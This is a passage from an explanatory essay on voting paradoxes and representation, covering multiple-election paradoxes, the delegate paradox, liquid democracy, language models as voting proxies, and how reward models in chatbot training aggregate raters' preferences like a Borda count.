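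The paradox can also be prevented by voters having similar opinions. Laffond and Lainé prove that, in large electorates, it cannot occur if no two voters disagree on more than about 41 per cent of the issues, however many people hold each set of views. Members of one party might meet this condition, but an electorate fails it if even two people disagree about everything.

Even without these conditions, the paradox may be rare in small groups. With five voters and three issues, it occurs only if three voters each win on a different single issue and the other two win on all three. There are 10 ways to choose the three voters, 6 ways to match them with the issues, and 8 possible sets of winning positions. That makes 480 profiles out of 32,768, or about 1.5 per cent. This figure, like those for the discursive dilemma, assumes that all profiles are equally likely.

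### Winning combinations that nobody chose

When people vote on several questions at once, the winning answers may form a combination that appears on no ballot. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) calls it a paradox when the winning combination receives the fewest votes of any combination. In one of the paper's examples, restated here for three propositions, thirteen people vote as follows.

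| Yes or no to each proposition | YYY | YYN | YNY | NYY | YNN | NYN | NNY | NNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The first proposition fails and the other two pass, each by seven votes to six. The result is NYY, the only combination that nobody chose. It wins because nine of the thirteen voters chose YYY, NYN or NNY, which each differ from it on only one proposition. Scarsini (1998) showed in *A strong paradox of multiple elections* that the combinations close to the winner can also all receive no votes.

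Brams and colleagues examined the ballots of about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County who voted on 28 California propositions in 1990, and found that nobody had voted for the winning side on all 28. This is less surprising given that 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations of votes, most of which must go unused.

The three environmental bond measures on the same ballot, mentioned earlier, are better evidence. The winning combination ranked fifth of the eight possible combinations, with less than 6 per cent of the ballots. Twenty-six per cent of ballots were for all three measures and 25 per cent were against all three. Brams and colleagues consider the result a hodgepodge. But because the two large blocs nearly cancelled each other out, people who had distinguished between the measures decided the outcome, which is not obviously a bad way to decide.

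The same pattern can occur in a legislature. In 1993, the United States House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18 per cent of members voted for both. Only Democrats voted for the budget, while three-quarters of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats supported the trade agreement. Both laws could still take effect despite the low support for the pair, because they were compatible.

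A combination that nobody chose may still suit most people. Ballots show only each person's favourite combination, and a voter whose favourite differs from the result on one proposition may be nearly satisfied, depending on how she connects the propositions.

### When one answer depends on another

A person's preferences are *separable* if what she wants on each issue does not depend on the outcome of the others, and *non-separable* otherwise. For example, a resident who wants a new bus line only if the town does not build a road has non-separable preferences.

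Suppose the council votes on a road, a library extension and a swimming pool.

| | Road? | Library? | Pool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Cora | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

All three projects pass. As with the three marches in an earlier section, each councillor gets their way on two of the three questions, which is a reasonable compromise if their preferences are separable.

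Suppose instead that each councillor would be content with any two projects but thinks that paying for all three would ruin the town. Ada votes against the pool only because she expects the road and the library to pass. The ballots are the same, but the council has now chosen the combination that every member ranks last of the eight. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou 2000) shows that this can happen when some voters have non-separable preferences. It also shows that issue-by-issue voting can select a result that would lose a direct vote against every alternative.

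Concern about cost is a common-sense reason for a voter's preference on one proposal to depend on whether others pass. *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) presents a mathematical model in which this concern makes voters' preferences non-separable. These voters can't mark "yes, unless the other two pass" on an ordinary ballot, so they have to guess how everyone else will vote.

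### Contradictions and conflicting counts

Grandi describes these paradoxes and the discursive dilemma in the same way. People answer several yes-or-no questions, and a constraint links the answers. A paradox occurs when every person's answers satisfy the constraint but the group's do not. In the contract case, the constraint is the law. For the Ostrogorski paradox, Grandi adds the choice of party as a fourth question. The constraint is that a voter chooses Party Y if and only if she agrees with it on at least two issues. Every voter in the table satisfies this, but a majority agrees with Party Y on each of the three issues and a majority chooses Party X.

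Grandi proves that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting always respects a constraint if and only if the constraint is equivalent to a list of "or" statements that each link at most two answers. Majority voting therefore always respects "no northern road or no southern road", which links two answers, but can violate "no contract, or no breach, or the defendant is liable", which links three. The result corresponds to the earlier one about minimally inconsistent sets with two members, and a group can use it to check its questions before anyone votes.

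The paradoxes share a form, but how serious each one is depends on whether the constraint applies to the group as well as to its members.

| Case | Constraint that every voter satisfies | Does it bind the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract case | Liability requires a contract and a breach, and nothing else | Yes, because the court must apply the law |
| Ostrogorski paradox | Choose the party you agree with on most issues | No |
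| Three projects with money for two | Do not accept all three | Yes, because the town cannot pay |
| Multiple elections with unconnected questions | None is needed | No |

An electorate can choose Party X while preferring Party Y's policies without contradicting itself, unlike a court that finds a contract and a breach but no liability. "Most voters prefer Party X" and "most voters prefer Party Y's position on taxes" can both be true, and Party X can carry out its whole programme. The table shows a conflict between two ways of counting, and somebody has to decide which should determine the result.

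Grandi admits that no constraint seems to cause the paradox of multiple elections directly. One can always add a constraint afterwards, such as "the result must match somebody's ballot", which every voter satisfies automatically. But Los Angeles County had no reason to require that at least one voter agree with all 28 results. If the questions compete for the same money, however, the constraint existed before the vote, and the group has to drop something.

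### Voting on whole packages

People can express non-separable preferences if the ballot lists whole packages. Ada could then vote for "road and library, no pool" without guessing the other results.

The main practical problem with voting on packages is the number of options, which doubles with each question. Three bond measures make eight packages, and 28 propositions make 268 million. Brams and colleagues suggest letting people approve several packages or rank them, but they think ranking more than about eight could become a burden. If people may choose only one package, the winner may have little support. In Los Angeles County, such a vote on the three bonds might have passed all of them with 26 per cent support.

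Package votes also leave open how to compare the packages. If the five voters in the first table each name their favourite, YYY wins with two votes, because the other three each name a different package. If they instead vote for or against YYY, it loses three to two.

Comparing packages in pairs does not produce a stable winner either. XXX beats YYY by three to two. But YXX beats XXX, because the two packages differ only on taxes, where the majority prefers Y. YYX then beats YXX, and YYY beats YYX, all by three to two. This brings the group back to YYY, so whoever decides when to stop voting decides the result. Baharav and colleagues explain that if all voters weight the issues in the same way, a package that goes against the majority on any issue that matters to them loses to the same package with that issue reversed. Only YYY could therefore be unbeaten, and it loses to XXX, so no package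 can end the cycle.

A group could settle for a package that survives a vote, meaning that it has no more opponents than supporters. In *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) prove that if all issues count equally, some such package always agrees with the majority on more than half of them, and they give a method for finding one in a practical amount of time. For the five voters, YYX passes by four votes to one, but Voter 3 opposes it and disagrees with every part of it. XYY and YXY pass by the same margin at the expense of Voters 1 and 2 respectively, so the group's choice among the three packages determines which voter loses on every issue.

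### Sequential votes and vote trading

If the council votes on one project at a time and announces each result, its members no longer have to guess. Suppose the road passes first, and then the library. Ben and Cora wanted the pool, but they now vote against it because it would be the third project. The council avoids the result that everyone considers worst.

The drawback is that the result depends on the order of the votes, as in the sequential priority procedure. If the library comes last, the road and the pool pass, which is Ben's favourite combination instead of Ada's. A chair can easily work out the effect of the order with three projects. This is harder with many issues, as Constantinescu and Wattenhofer note, citing earlier research on how a chair might choose the order.

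Order can matter even more when members vote on alternatives in pairs. In 1846, the House of Representatives considered giving President Polk two million dollars to negotiate a territorial settlement with Mexico. The Wilmot Proviso would have banned slavery in any land acquired. Brams and colleagues use political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of the members' preferences, which implies that the money with the ban would beat the money without it by 93 to 79, the money without the ban would beat doing nothing by about 130 to 42, and doing nothing would beat the money with the ban by 107 to 65. If members had followed these preferences in two successive votes, the option held back for the second vote would always have won.

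If the five voters in the first table have separable preferences, they still choose YYY when they vote sequentially, because learning the result on taxes gives none of them a reason to change their answer on schools.

Vote trading can change that result. Voters 1, 2 and 3 could all agree to support X on every issue. Each would give up the one issue on which they side with Y and win the other two. Voters 4 and 5 would then lose on everything. The bargain gives each partner a reason to cheat. If Voters 2 and 3 keep their promises, Voter 1 can vote for Y on taxes and win on all three issues. Voters 2 and 3 could see that she broke her promise if votes were recorded, but not if the ballot were secret.

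A trade is easier to defend when it benefits everyone, as it would for the three projects. Any councillor could prevent the worst result by withdrawing support for one project, but each would rather let a colleague do so, and a bargain settles who does. Lacy and Niou find that both sequential voting and vote trading prevent results that everyone considers worse than every alternative, and that legislatures are better suited to both than referendums are. A council can arrange either in an evening, but a whole town would need several polling days for sequential voting, and vote trading would depend on promises that nobody could check. A town that wants a referendum on three projects competing for the same money would do better to let people rank the eight packages.

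## Representatives and proxies

A legislature decides hundreds of questions between elections, far too many for voters to rank packages of answers, so they choose a representative to decide for them. If the voters share a general outlook but hold specific views that do not follow from it, their representative will sometimes have to go against either the outlook or the specific views.

### The delegate paradox

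Broockman (2015), in *Public Opinion and Political Representation*, gives an example with five voters and five bills. Each voter takes the liberal side (the left, in American usage) on a different set of three bills. In the table, L is a liberal answer and C a conservative one.

| | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 | Bill 4 | Bill 5 | Liberal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | L | C | L | C | L | 3 of 5 |
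| Voter 2 | C | L | L | L | C | 3 of 5 |
| Voter 3 | L | L | L | C | C | 3 of 5 |
| Voter 4 | L | C | C | L | L | 3 of 5 |
| Voter 5 | C | L | C | L | L | 3 of 5 |
| Majority | L | L | L | L | L | 5 of 5 |

A representative who follows the majority on all five bills votes liberal every time, so she looks extreme compared with each of her voters. Ahler and Broockman named this pattern in *The Delegate Paradox* and argue that it misleads anyone who judges politicians by how far their overall ideology is from their constituents'.

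They compare two measures of representation, which in their simplest form are

ideological distance = | the representative's share of liberal votes − the voters' average share of liberal answers |

issue agreement = the number of answers that match the representative's vote ÷ (voters × bills).

| Representative | Ideological distance | Issue agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every majority | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 15 of 25 (60%) |
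| Votes exactly like Voter 1 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 13 of 25 (52%) |

Any representative who casts three liberal votes and two conservative ones has a distance of zero, whichever bills she votes conservative on. But each conservative vote matches two voters instead of three, so she agrees with her constituents less. The representative who copies Voter 1 agrees with Voters 2 and 5 on only one bill each.

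Following the majority on every issue always gives the highest possible issue agreement, but it doesn't always give most voters what they want on most issues. In the Ostrogorski table, three of the five voters disagreed with two of the three majorities. Here, every voter gets their way on three of the five bills.

Ahler and Broockman found a similar pattern among real constituents. In the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey, people say how they would have voted on bills that came before Congress. Of the five respondents in the ideological middle of Adam Schiff's California district in 2009, three took the liberal side on four of five bills, and the other two did so on three. A majority of the five supported each bill, and Schiff voted for all of them, matching 18 of the respondents' 25 answers. A representative who differed from him only by opposing the economic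 stimulus would have had an overall record more like these voters' but matched 17 answers.

### Surveys and choices between candidates

To see how common this is, Ahler and Broockman combined about 240,000 survey responses from six years between 2008 and 2016 with census data, and estimated the majority's view on each bill in every House district. They then calculated the ideology of an imaginary member for each district who always followed its majority. The typical voter in most districts was near the middle of the scale, but the imaginary members formed two separate groups, one on the left and one on the right.

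Actual members of Congress were even further apart, especially Republicans, so the paradox explains only some of the division. On average, Democrats voted with their district's majority 69 per cent of the time and Republicans 52 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from voting at random.

Ahler and Broockman also compared each member with every possible combination of votes on the same bills. Most of the combinations that looked more moderate agreed with the district less often than the member did. But the comparison includes many combinations that no politician would offer. A moderate who departed from the majority only where opinion was almost evenly divided would lose little agreement with the district, as the stimulus example shows.

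They have stronger evidence against using ideology to identify the members who represent their districts badly. They calculated the correlation between the two measures for each party in each of the six years. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.75, and eight of the twelve were below 0.15. A member's ideological distance from the district was therefore usually a poor guide to how often the member voted as the district wanted.

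Voters might still care about ideology for its own sake. In January 2014, Ahler and Broockman asked 1,240 Americans 27 yes-or-no questions about policy. Two months later, 513 of them returned and chose between invented politicians, each described by positions on four of the issues. In one experiment, the researchers tailored the two politicians to each participant. One had an overall ideology close to the participant's but disagreed with them on all four issues. The other agreed on all four but was further away ideologically.

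Such a pair is possible because a moderate participant has both liberal and conservative views. A politician who shares only her conservative views looks very conservative. One who opposes two of her liberal views and two of her conservative ones looks moderate, like her, but disagrees with her on all four issues.

Of the 132 participants who faced this choice without prompting, 67 per cent chose the politician who agreed with them on the issues. Another 127 first saw a line showing where scholars would place both politicians between liberal and conservative, and 71 per cent of them made the same choice. The result therefore does not seem to come from people failing to notice the politicians' ideology.

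The choice was lopsided, because a real moderate would agree with a moderate voter on at least some issues. Another experiment randomized the politicians' positions. Participants tended to prefer the politician ideologically closer to them, but this tendency almost disappeared after Ahler and Broockman controlled for agreement on the four issues.

### The case for measuring overall ideology

Researchers who prefer an overall measure treat a survey like a school exam, where any single answer may be a slip or a guess but the total gives a good estimate of the pupil's ability. People may misread a question about one bill or answer it carelessly, but a score based on many answers averages out the mistakes.

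This is a good reason not to trust one person's answer to one question, but a weaker objection to estimates of a majority's view. Suppose 60 per cent of a district supports a bill, and one person in five gives the opposite of their real view. The survey will show support of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56 per cent, which is a smaller majority but still in favour of the bill. Random mistakes can reverse the majority only by chance in a small sample, or if people are more likely to make them in one direction.

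A better argument for judging candidates by their general outlook is that representatives have to vote on emergencies and amendments that nobody foresaw at the election. Voters may have no view on many of these, and a candidate's outlook is then the best available guide to what she will do. Participants in the experiments saw only four positions, so they had reason to think about the rest. Ahler and Broockman reply that people who lean left or right should have guessed that the ideologically closer politician belonged to their party and shared their other views, yet most still rejected that politician.

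The overall measure is also flawed because, as Broockman shows, it captures how consistently people take one side, not how extreme their views are. He imagines a voter who wants to ban gay people from teaching in public schools and also wants open borders. She gives one conservative and one liberal answer to two yes-or-no questions, so the scale places her in the centre. A legislator who supports civil unions but not same-sex marriage, and would limit only low-skilled immigration, gives two conservative answers and appears as conservative as possible. The questions are too coarse to show that his views are milder than hers.

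Donald Trump's first campaign for the Republican nomination shows how little a moderate score can reveal. One rating in 2015 placed him well to the left of his Republican rivals because he combined liberal and conservative positions. Ahler and Broockman surveyed 933 Americans that October and found that people with moderate scores were slightly more likely to support him. Among those they also asked about immigration, conservative views on immigration predicted support much more strongly, and moderate scores no longer reliably predicted it.

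An overall score is therefore reasonable for forecasting votes on questions that voters have not considered, but it is a poor test of whether a representative did what voters wanted on questions they have considered.

### Legislators and voters on the same law

Surveys usually ask about the idea behind a law, but voters may object to its details. Matsusaka's *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* avoids this problem by comparing legislators' and citizens' votes on the same text. In 23 American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a law the legislature has just passed. Matsusaka found 33 such laws in ten states between 2000 and 2022 for which he could get the referendum results by legislative district. He then checked whether each of 4,192 votes by legislators matched the majority in the legislator's district.

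They matched 66 per cent of the time. Since citizens challenged all of these laws, Matsusaka expects agreement to be higher on ordinary ones. As evidence, he cites agreement of 80 per cent on laws that voters upheld and 49 per cent on those they repealed. However, some of that gap is automatic, because every law in the sample had passed. Most legislators had therefore voted yes, and they were bound to agree more often with voters who also said yes.

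Matsusaka classified legislators as progressive or conservative from their records, and laws mainly from how the parties had voted on them. Legislators voted with their district 93 per cent of the time when their ideology matched the district's referendum vote, but only 28 per cent of the time when the two conflicted. When they conflicted, the figure was just 24 per cent even in districts where more than 70 per cent of voters were on one side.

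A legislator's record might reflect what the district wants, which would make ideology look more important than it is. Matsusaka therefore compared votes by the same legislator on different laws. Legislators were still about 64 percentage points more likely to vote as their district wanted when their own ideology favored the same position.

Voters' opinions did have some effect. Matsusaka estimated how likely a typical legislator was to support a law, depending on ideology and on support in the district.

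| Support for the law in the district | Legislator ideologically opposed | Legislator ideologically in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 78% |
| 50% | 35% | 86% |
| 60% | 50% | 94% |

A legislator who ideologically opposed a law was as likely to vote against it as for it, even when 60 per cent of the district supported it.

These disagreements usually arose because voters departed from their usual ideology on a specific question, and rarely because a district had chosen someone with the wrong general outlook. Judging by presidential elections, legislators were on the same side as their districts 88 per cent of the time, and this figure was almost the same whether or not the legislator's vote matched the district's. When the legislator voted against the district, the district had followed its usual ideology only 20 per cent of the time. A typical example would be a Republican district that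 supports a higher minimum wage while its Republican legislator votes against it.

Fear of losing the next election explained very little. Legislators from closely fought districts did not follow their voters more reliably, and legislators whom term limits barred from running again followed them only 1 to 3 percentage points less often, a difference that could be chance. Agreement was higher on laws that had been front-page news, but this result weakened when Matsusaka compared votes by the same legislator. There was some sign of pressure from party leaders, since legislators whose ideology conflicted with their district's view were much less likely to follow it when the vote in the legislature was close.

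Ignorance of voters' opinions doesn't fully explain why representatives vote against them either. In 2000, Alaska's legislature allowed a form of wolf hunting that voters had banned in a referendum less than four years earlier. Every legislator could look up how their district had voted in the earlier referendum. When the new law went to a referendum, 29 of the 40 House districts rejected it. Only 53 per cent of the votes cast in the state's House and 47 per cent in its Senate had matched the district's view in that second referendum.

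### Responsive and indicative representatives

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes two kinds of representative in *Representation, Responsive and Indicative* (2010), and the distinction helps to describe what these legislators were doing. A *responsive* representative does what the people she represents want because they want it. She may take instructions from them or try to work out their opinions. People choose an *indicative* representative because she resembles them. She makes up her own mind, and her conclusion is evidence of what they would have concluded.

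A responsive representative relies mainly on specific judgments, since she asks what her voters think of the bill in front of her. An indicative representative relies on her general resemblance to her voters and reaches the specific judgment herself. Most of the legislators in Matsusaka's sample behaved like indicative representatives. They shared their voters' outlook and followed it even on laws where the voters themselves departed from it.

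An assembly drawn by lot can reduce this problem because it can reflect the divisions in a district, which a single legislator cannot. Suppose 60 per cent of a district supports a law. One resident drawn by lot has a 60 per cent chance of supporting it, but an assembly of 101 such residents has about a 98 per cent chance of containing a majority for it. The same is true of any other law with that much support, even if it doesn't fit the district's general outlook. An assembly that deliberates may also change its mind, and then it indicates what the district would think after similar discussion rather than what it thinks now.

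Responsive representation has a different weakness, which is that majority views can contradict each other. A representative can follow all five majorities in Broockman's example because the bills are unconnected. But if most of her voters want a road and most oppose each possible route, following every majority means voting for the road and against every route. She needs some freedom to decide which instruction to set aside. An indicative representative can avoid the contradiction by being consistent in her own views, as any individual voter can.

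A representative should give voters' specific judgment more weight than their general outlook when they have considered the question and she can act on their answer without contradicting their other decisions. A recent referendum on the same question is about the clearest evidence of what voters have decided, so the Alaskan legislators needed a good reason to overrule it. Protecting a minority's rights could be such a reason on some issues, but it is hard to see how it would apply to wolf hunting. When voters have no specific view, or their views conflict, their general outlook is a reasonable guide.

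### A different proxy for each issue

A *proxy* is a person or program that casts a vote for someone else. In *liquid democracy*, each voter can vote directly on an issue or name a proxy for it, and the proxy can pass the vote on to someone else. Whoever finally votes casts all the votes that have reached them. The German Pirate Party and the Swedish party Demoex have used this system to decide how their representatives should act.

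Choosing proxies issue by issue seems to solve the problem of mixed views. Voter 1 in Broockman's example could name a liberal proxy for three bills and a conservative one for the other two, so she would no longer need a politician who shares her exact combination of views.

Christoff and Grossi (2017), in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy*, describe a ballot that lists, for each issue, a yes, a no or the name of another voter. To fill in a missing answer, one follows the chain of names to somebody who voted directly on that issue. Each issue has its own chain, so a single ballot can combine answers from different people, which becomes a problem when the issues are connected.

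Suppose a town can afford a road or a swimming pool, but not both. Ada wants the road and Ben wants the pool. Dora trusts Ada on transport and Ben on leisure, so she names Ada as her proxy for the road and Ben for the pool.

| | Road? | Pool? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | no |
| Ben | no | yes |
| Dora | yes (from Ada) | yes (from Ben) |
| Majority | yes | yes |

Ada's and Ben's ballots are consistent, but Dora's approves more than the town can pay for, and so does the majority. Dora is the only voter in both majorities, so their overlap does not ensure a consistent result. Liquid democracy can therefore produce contradictions even with two connected questions, where ordinary majority voting does not.

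Christoff and Grossi call a ballot *individually rational* if the voter's own answers and those inherited from proxies are consistent and include everything that follows from them. If all ballots meet this condition, majority voting with proxies gives the same result as ordinary majority voting on the completed ballots. The usual theorems then apply, including the one that implies oligarchy on some agendas. But Christoff and Grossi consider the condition highly unrealistic, because voters would have to find out how all their proxies were going to vote and change proxies whenever the answers clashed.

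Chains of proxies can also form a circle, and then nobody in the circle votes and everyone who relies on them loses their vote. If each person picked at random from yes, no and every possible proxy, the probability that nobody would vote directly on an issue would approach 1/e², or about 14 per cent, as the group grew, though real voters do not choose at random. Christoff and Grossi suggest asking everyone for a default answer, so that the majority default answer in a circle can replace the missing vote.

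### Repairing inconsistent ballots

One way to repair Dora's ballot is to treat a proxy's vote as advice that she copies only if it leaves her consistent. In Christoff and Grossi's version, all voters start with consistent answers of their own. They then copy their proxies' answers step by step, but a voter whose proxies' answers clash keeps their own answers on every issue. A voter with no opinion about the pool would have to form one, which she hoped to avoid by naming a proxy.

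In *Preserving Consistency in Multi-Issue Liquid Democracy*, Colley and Grandi compare four other repairs. One replaces as few delegations as possible with direct votes, and another follows every chain to its end and then changes as few inherited votes as possible. Both minimization problems are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time.

The other two repairs are fast to compute, but they require voters to rank the issues on which they name a proxy. Both add the inherited answers to the ballot in that order and reverse any answer that would make it inconsistent. One does this at each link in a chain of proxies, so that a voter inherits the proxy's repaired answers. The other follows all the chains first and then repairs each voter's ballot separately.

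An example adapted from Colley and Grandi shows the difference. A fourth resident, Evan, names Dora as his proxy on both projects. Dora ranks the road higher, while Evan ranks the pool higher. For the repair that uses people's own answers, suppose Dora and Evan each initially opposed both projects.

| Repair | Dora supports | Evan supports | Vote on the road | Vote on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
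| None | both | both | 3–1 | 3–1 |
| Keep own answers if the proxies clash | neither | neither | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Replace the fewest delegations | one project | the same one | 3–1 or 1–3 | the reverse |
| Change the fewest votes | one project | either one | 3–1, 2–2 or 1–3 | the reverse |
| Use priorities at each link | road | road | 3–1 | 1–3 |
| Use priorities after following the chains | road | pool | 2–2 | 2–2 |

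The same four people can approve the road, approve the pool, reject both or tie, depending on a technical choice that few of them would notice. The rule of making the fewest changes does not determine which project Dora should support, so another rule has to decide.

Using priorities at each link seems closest to what Evan asked for, because he trusted Dora on both projects and this method has him vote as she does. If the computer follows the chains first, he votes against her on both, because his answers come directly from Ada and Ben. That could still be reasonable if he chose Dora for her skill in finding experts rather than for her judgment about the projects.

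Jain, Sornat and Talmon, in *Preserving Consistency for Liquid Knapsack Voting*, study the same difficulty in city budgeting, where residents may approve any set of projects within a fixed budget. A resident who copies yes votes from several proxies can easily exceed the limit. According to Colley and Grandi, finding the smallest number of delegations to change so that ballots stay within the limit is manageable only under tight restrictions, such as allowing each resident to delegate on at most one project.

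A town could avoid these repairs by requiring voters to give connected questions to the same proxy. If Dora had to choose either Ada or Ben for both projects, she would inherit a consistent ballot. But she could not use a different expert for each project, and somebody would have to decide which questions are connected. When there are only a few clashes, it would be better to show Dora the two yes votes and ask which she wants to keep, because only she knows whether she would rather have the road or the pool.

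### Software that infers specific votes

A program could also act as a proxy by learning a person's general views and predicting their votes on specific questions. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) carried out an early test in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. They asked Brazilians to compare policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. They trained language models on some of the answers and used the models to predict others.

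The models' predictions were more accurate than a "bundle rule", which assumed that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own political side. Adding the predictions to a random sample of participants also improved the estimate of the whole group's preferences compared with the sample alone. This suggests that the models captured some views that cross party lines. But the bundle rule is easy to beat because it ignores every specific view that departs from a person's general outlook, so a program can be more accurate than the rule and still be too unreliable to vote on anyone's behalf.

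A larger test the following year gave less encouraging results for individuals. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Advancement* (2025), Peng and colleagues used language models to imitate individual Americans who had already answered a long series of questions, and compared the models' answers with the people's own on 164 measures in 19 new studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2. Detailed personal information helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer.

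Most of these studies were not about political votes, and newer models may do better. The imitations were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. If software proxies had the same pattern of errors, their votes would match these people's views more often than other people's.

A better model cannot recover information that a profile does not contain. All five voters in Broockman's example have the same overall score, so a program given only this score could not tell them apart. It would do best by predicting a liberal vote from every voter on every bill. Those predictions would be wrong for 10 of the 25 answers and would turn five narrow majorities into unanimous ones.

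Such guesses can also reverse a result. Suppose 100 residents vote on a road toll, and the program's only data on each person is whether they are on the left or the right. Sixty per cent of those on the left support the toll, compared with 10 per cent of those on the right.

| Outlook | Residents | Support the toll | Program's best guess for each | Votes cast for the toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 60 | 36 | yes | 60 |
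| Right | 40 | 4 | no | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | | 60 |

The program is right about 72 of the 100 residents, but the toll passes by 60 to 40 when it should have failed by the same margin. The program votes in favour for 24 people on the left who oppose the toll, and against for only 4 people on the right who support it, so its mistakes do not cancel out. Adding up the probabilities instead gives the correct total of 0.6 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 40 votes in favour. That would be a good opinion poll, but no resident could check whether the program had cast their own vote correctly.

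Predicting each answer separately can make a ballot inconsistent. Suppose a program estimates a 30 per cent chance that a resident wants a northern road, a 30 per cent chance that she wants a southern road, and a 40 per cent chance that she wants no road. If it gives the more likely answer to each question, it votes for a road but against both routes. If it chooses the most likely complete position, it votes against a road, although there is a 60 per cent chance that she wants one.

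A program could reduce both kinds of error by asking the person whenever its prediction is uncertain or its answers conflict. In the toll example, it would ask the 60 residents on the left and vote on behalf of the 40 on the right. If those 60 answered truthfully, the toll would get 36 votes and fail. The program would still misrepresent the four supporters on the right unless it also showed them their votes and gave them time to object.

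## Ratings of single answers in AI training

Companies that train chatbots combine many people's judgments into a single system that answers everybody, whereas a software proxy is meant to vote as one person would. The most common training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people judge single answers and the company derives a general standard from their choices.

### From comparisons to a general standard

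Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure, which has three steps:

1. People see a prompt with two answers to it and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a *reward model* to these choices. It gives a score to any answer to any prompt, and the fit makes preferred answers tend to score higher.
3. Developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

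The raters don't have to state a rule. The reward model is built entirely from their specific judgments, but it works as a general standard because it scores answers they never compared, to prompts they never saw, for users nobody consulted.

Most developers fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

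P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The formula does not distinguish between raters. If 60 per cent of raters always prefer A and 40 per cent always prefer B, the model receives the same data as if every rater chose A 60 per cent of the time.

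### What the scores reward

When raters disagree, the Bradley-Terry fit combines their preferences by a known voting rule. An answer's *Borda score* is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Halpern and colleagues show that the fit ranks answers exactly by Borda score if it can assign any score to each answer and there is enough data. The mathematics behind this goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

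The best fit maximizes the probability of the observed choices, so the derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero. This implies that the average win rate the model predicts for each answer equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher fitted score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same set of answers, so fitted scores and Borda scores rank the answers in the same order.

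Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether the town should build a road, and twenty people judge three possible answers. One recommends the road, one gives a balanced account of both sides, and one declines to advise. Nine people rank them in that order. Three want a short reply and rank the recommendation first, the refusal second and the balanced account last. The other eight don't want a chatbot to take sides, so they rank the balanced account first, the refusal second and the recommendation last.

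| Answer | Preferred to "recommend" | Preferred to "balanced" | Preferred to "decline" | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Balanced | 40% | | 85% | 62.5% | 0.07 |
| Decline | 40% | 15% | | 27.5% | −0.93 |

Only the differences between fitted scores matter, so the table sets the first one to 0. A majority prefers the recommendation to each of the other answers, but the balanced answer gets the highest score because hardly anyone ranks it last. The model predicts that only 48 per cent of people would prefer the recommendation to the balanced answer, but 60 per cent do.

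Whether this is a fault depends on what the chatbot is for. Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable, which suits a chatbot that serves a whole town. Critics of the rule say it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting a model, discarding the minority votes as noise. This can change which answer ranks first. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win. The recommendation wins two, the balanced answer one and the refusal none, so the recommendation comes first.

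Small differences in score can also have large effects on the trained chatbot. In the idealised version of the third step, the chatbot's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to

(its old probability) × e^(β × r),

where β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the recommendation and the balanced answer were equally likely before training. If β is 1, the balanced answer becomes only 1.07 times as likely as the recommendation. If β is 50, it becomes about 36 times as likely, and users almost never see the answer that most raters preferred.

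### Near-duplicate answers

People usually compare answers from a language model, which often produces the same answer in different words. Suppose it produces a second wording of the recommendation, and raters are evenly split between the two. The Borda scores change even though nobody has changed their mind.

| Answer | One version of the recommendation | Two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend (each version) | (60 + 60)/2 = 60% | (60 + 60 + 50)/3 = 56.7% |
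| Balanced | (40 + 85)/2 = 62.5% | (40 + 40 + 85)/3 = 55% |
| Decline | (40 + 15)/2 = 27.5% | (40 + 40 + 15)/3 = 31.7% |

The recommendation now comes first because the balanced answer faces a stronger rival twice, while each version of the recommendation faces its own copy and draws. A copy of the refusal would have helped the balanced answer instead, because the balanced answer easily beats refusals. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that near-copies are rare among restaurants or candidates but common among a chatbot's answers. A similar problem arises in the contract case when a clerk lists the same question twice.

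Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect. Halpern and colleagues report a proposal by Procaccia and colleagues to weight each answer by how much of the range of possible answers lies closest to it. Two near-copies then share roughly the weight that one would have had alone. If each version of the recommendation counts half in the example, the balanced answer's score returns to 62.5 per cent and it comes first again. The method needs a measure of how similar two answers are, so someone still has to decide which differences in wording matter for the purpose at hand, such as whether to treat a polite refusal and a rude one as near-copies.

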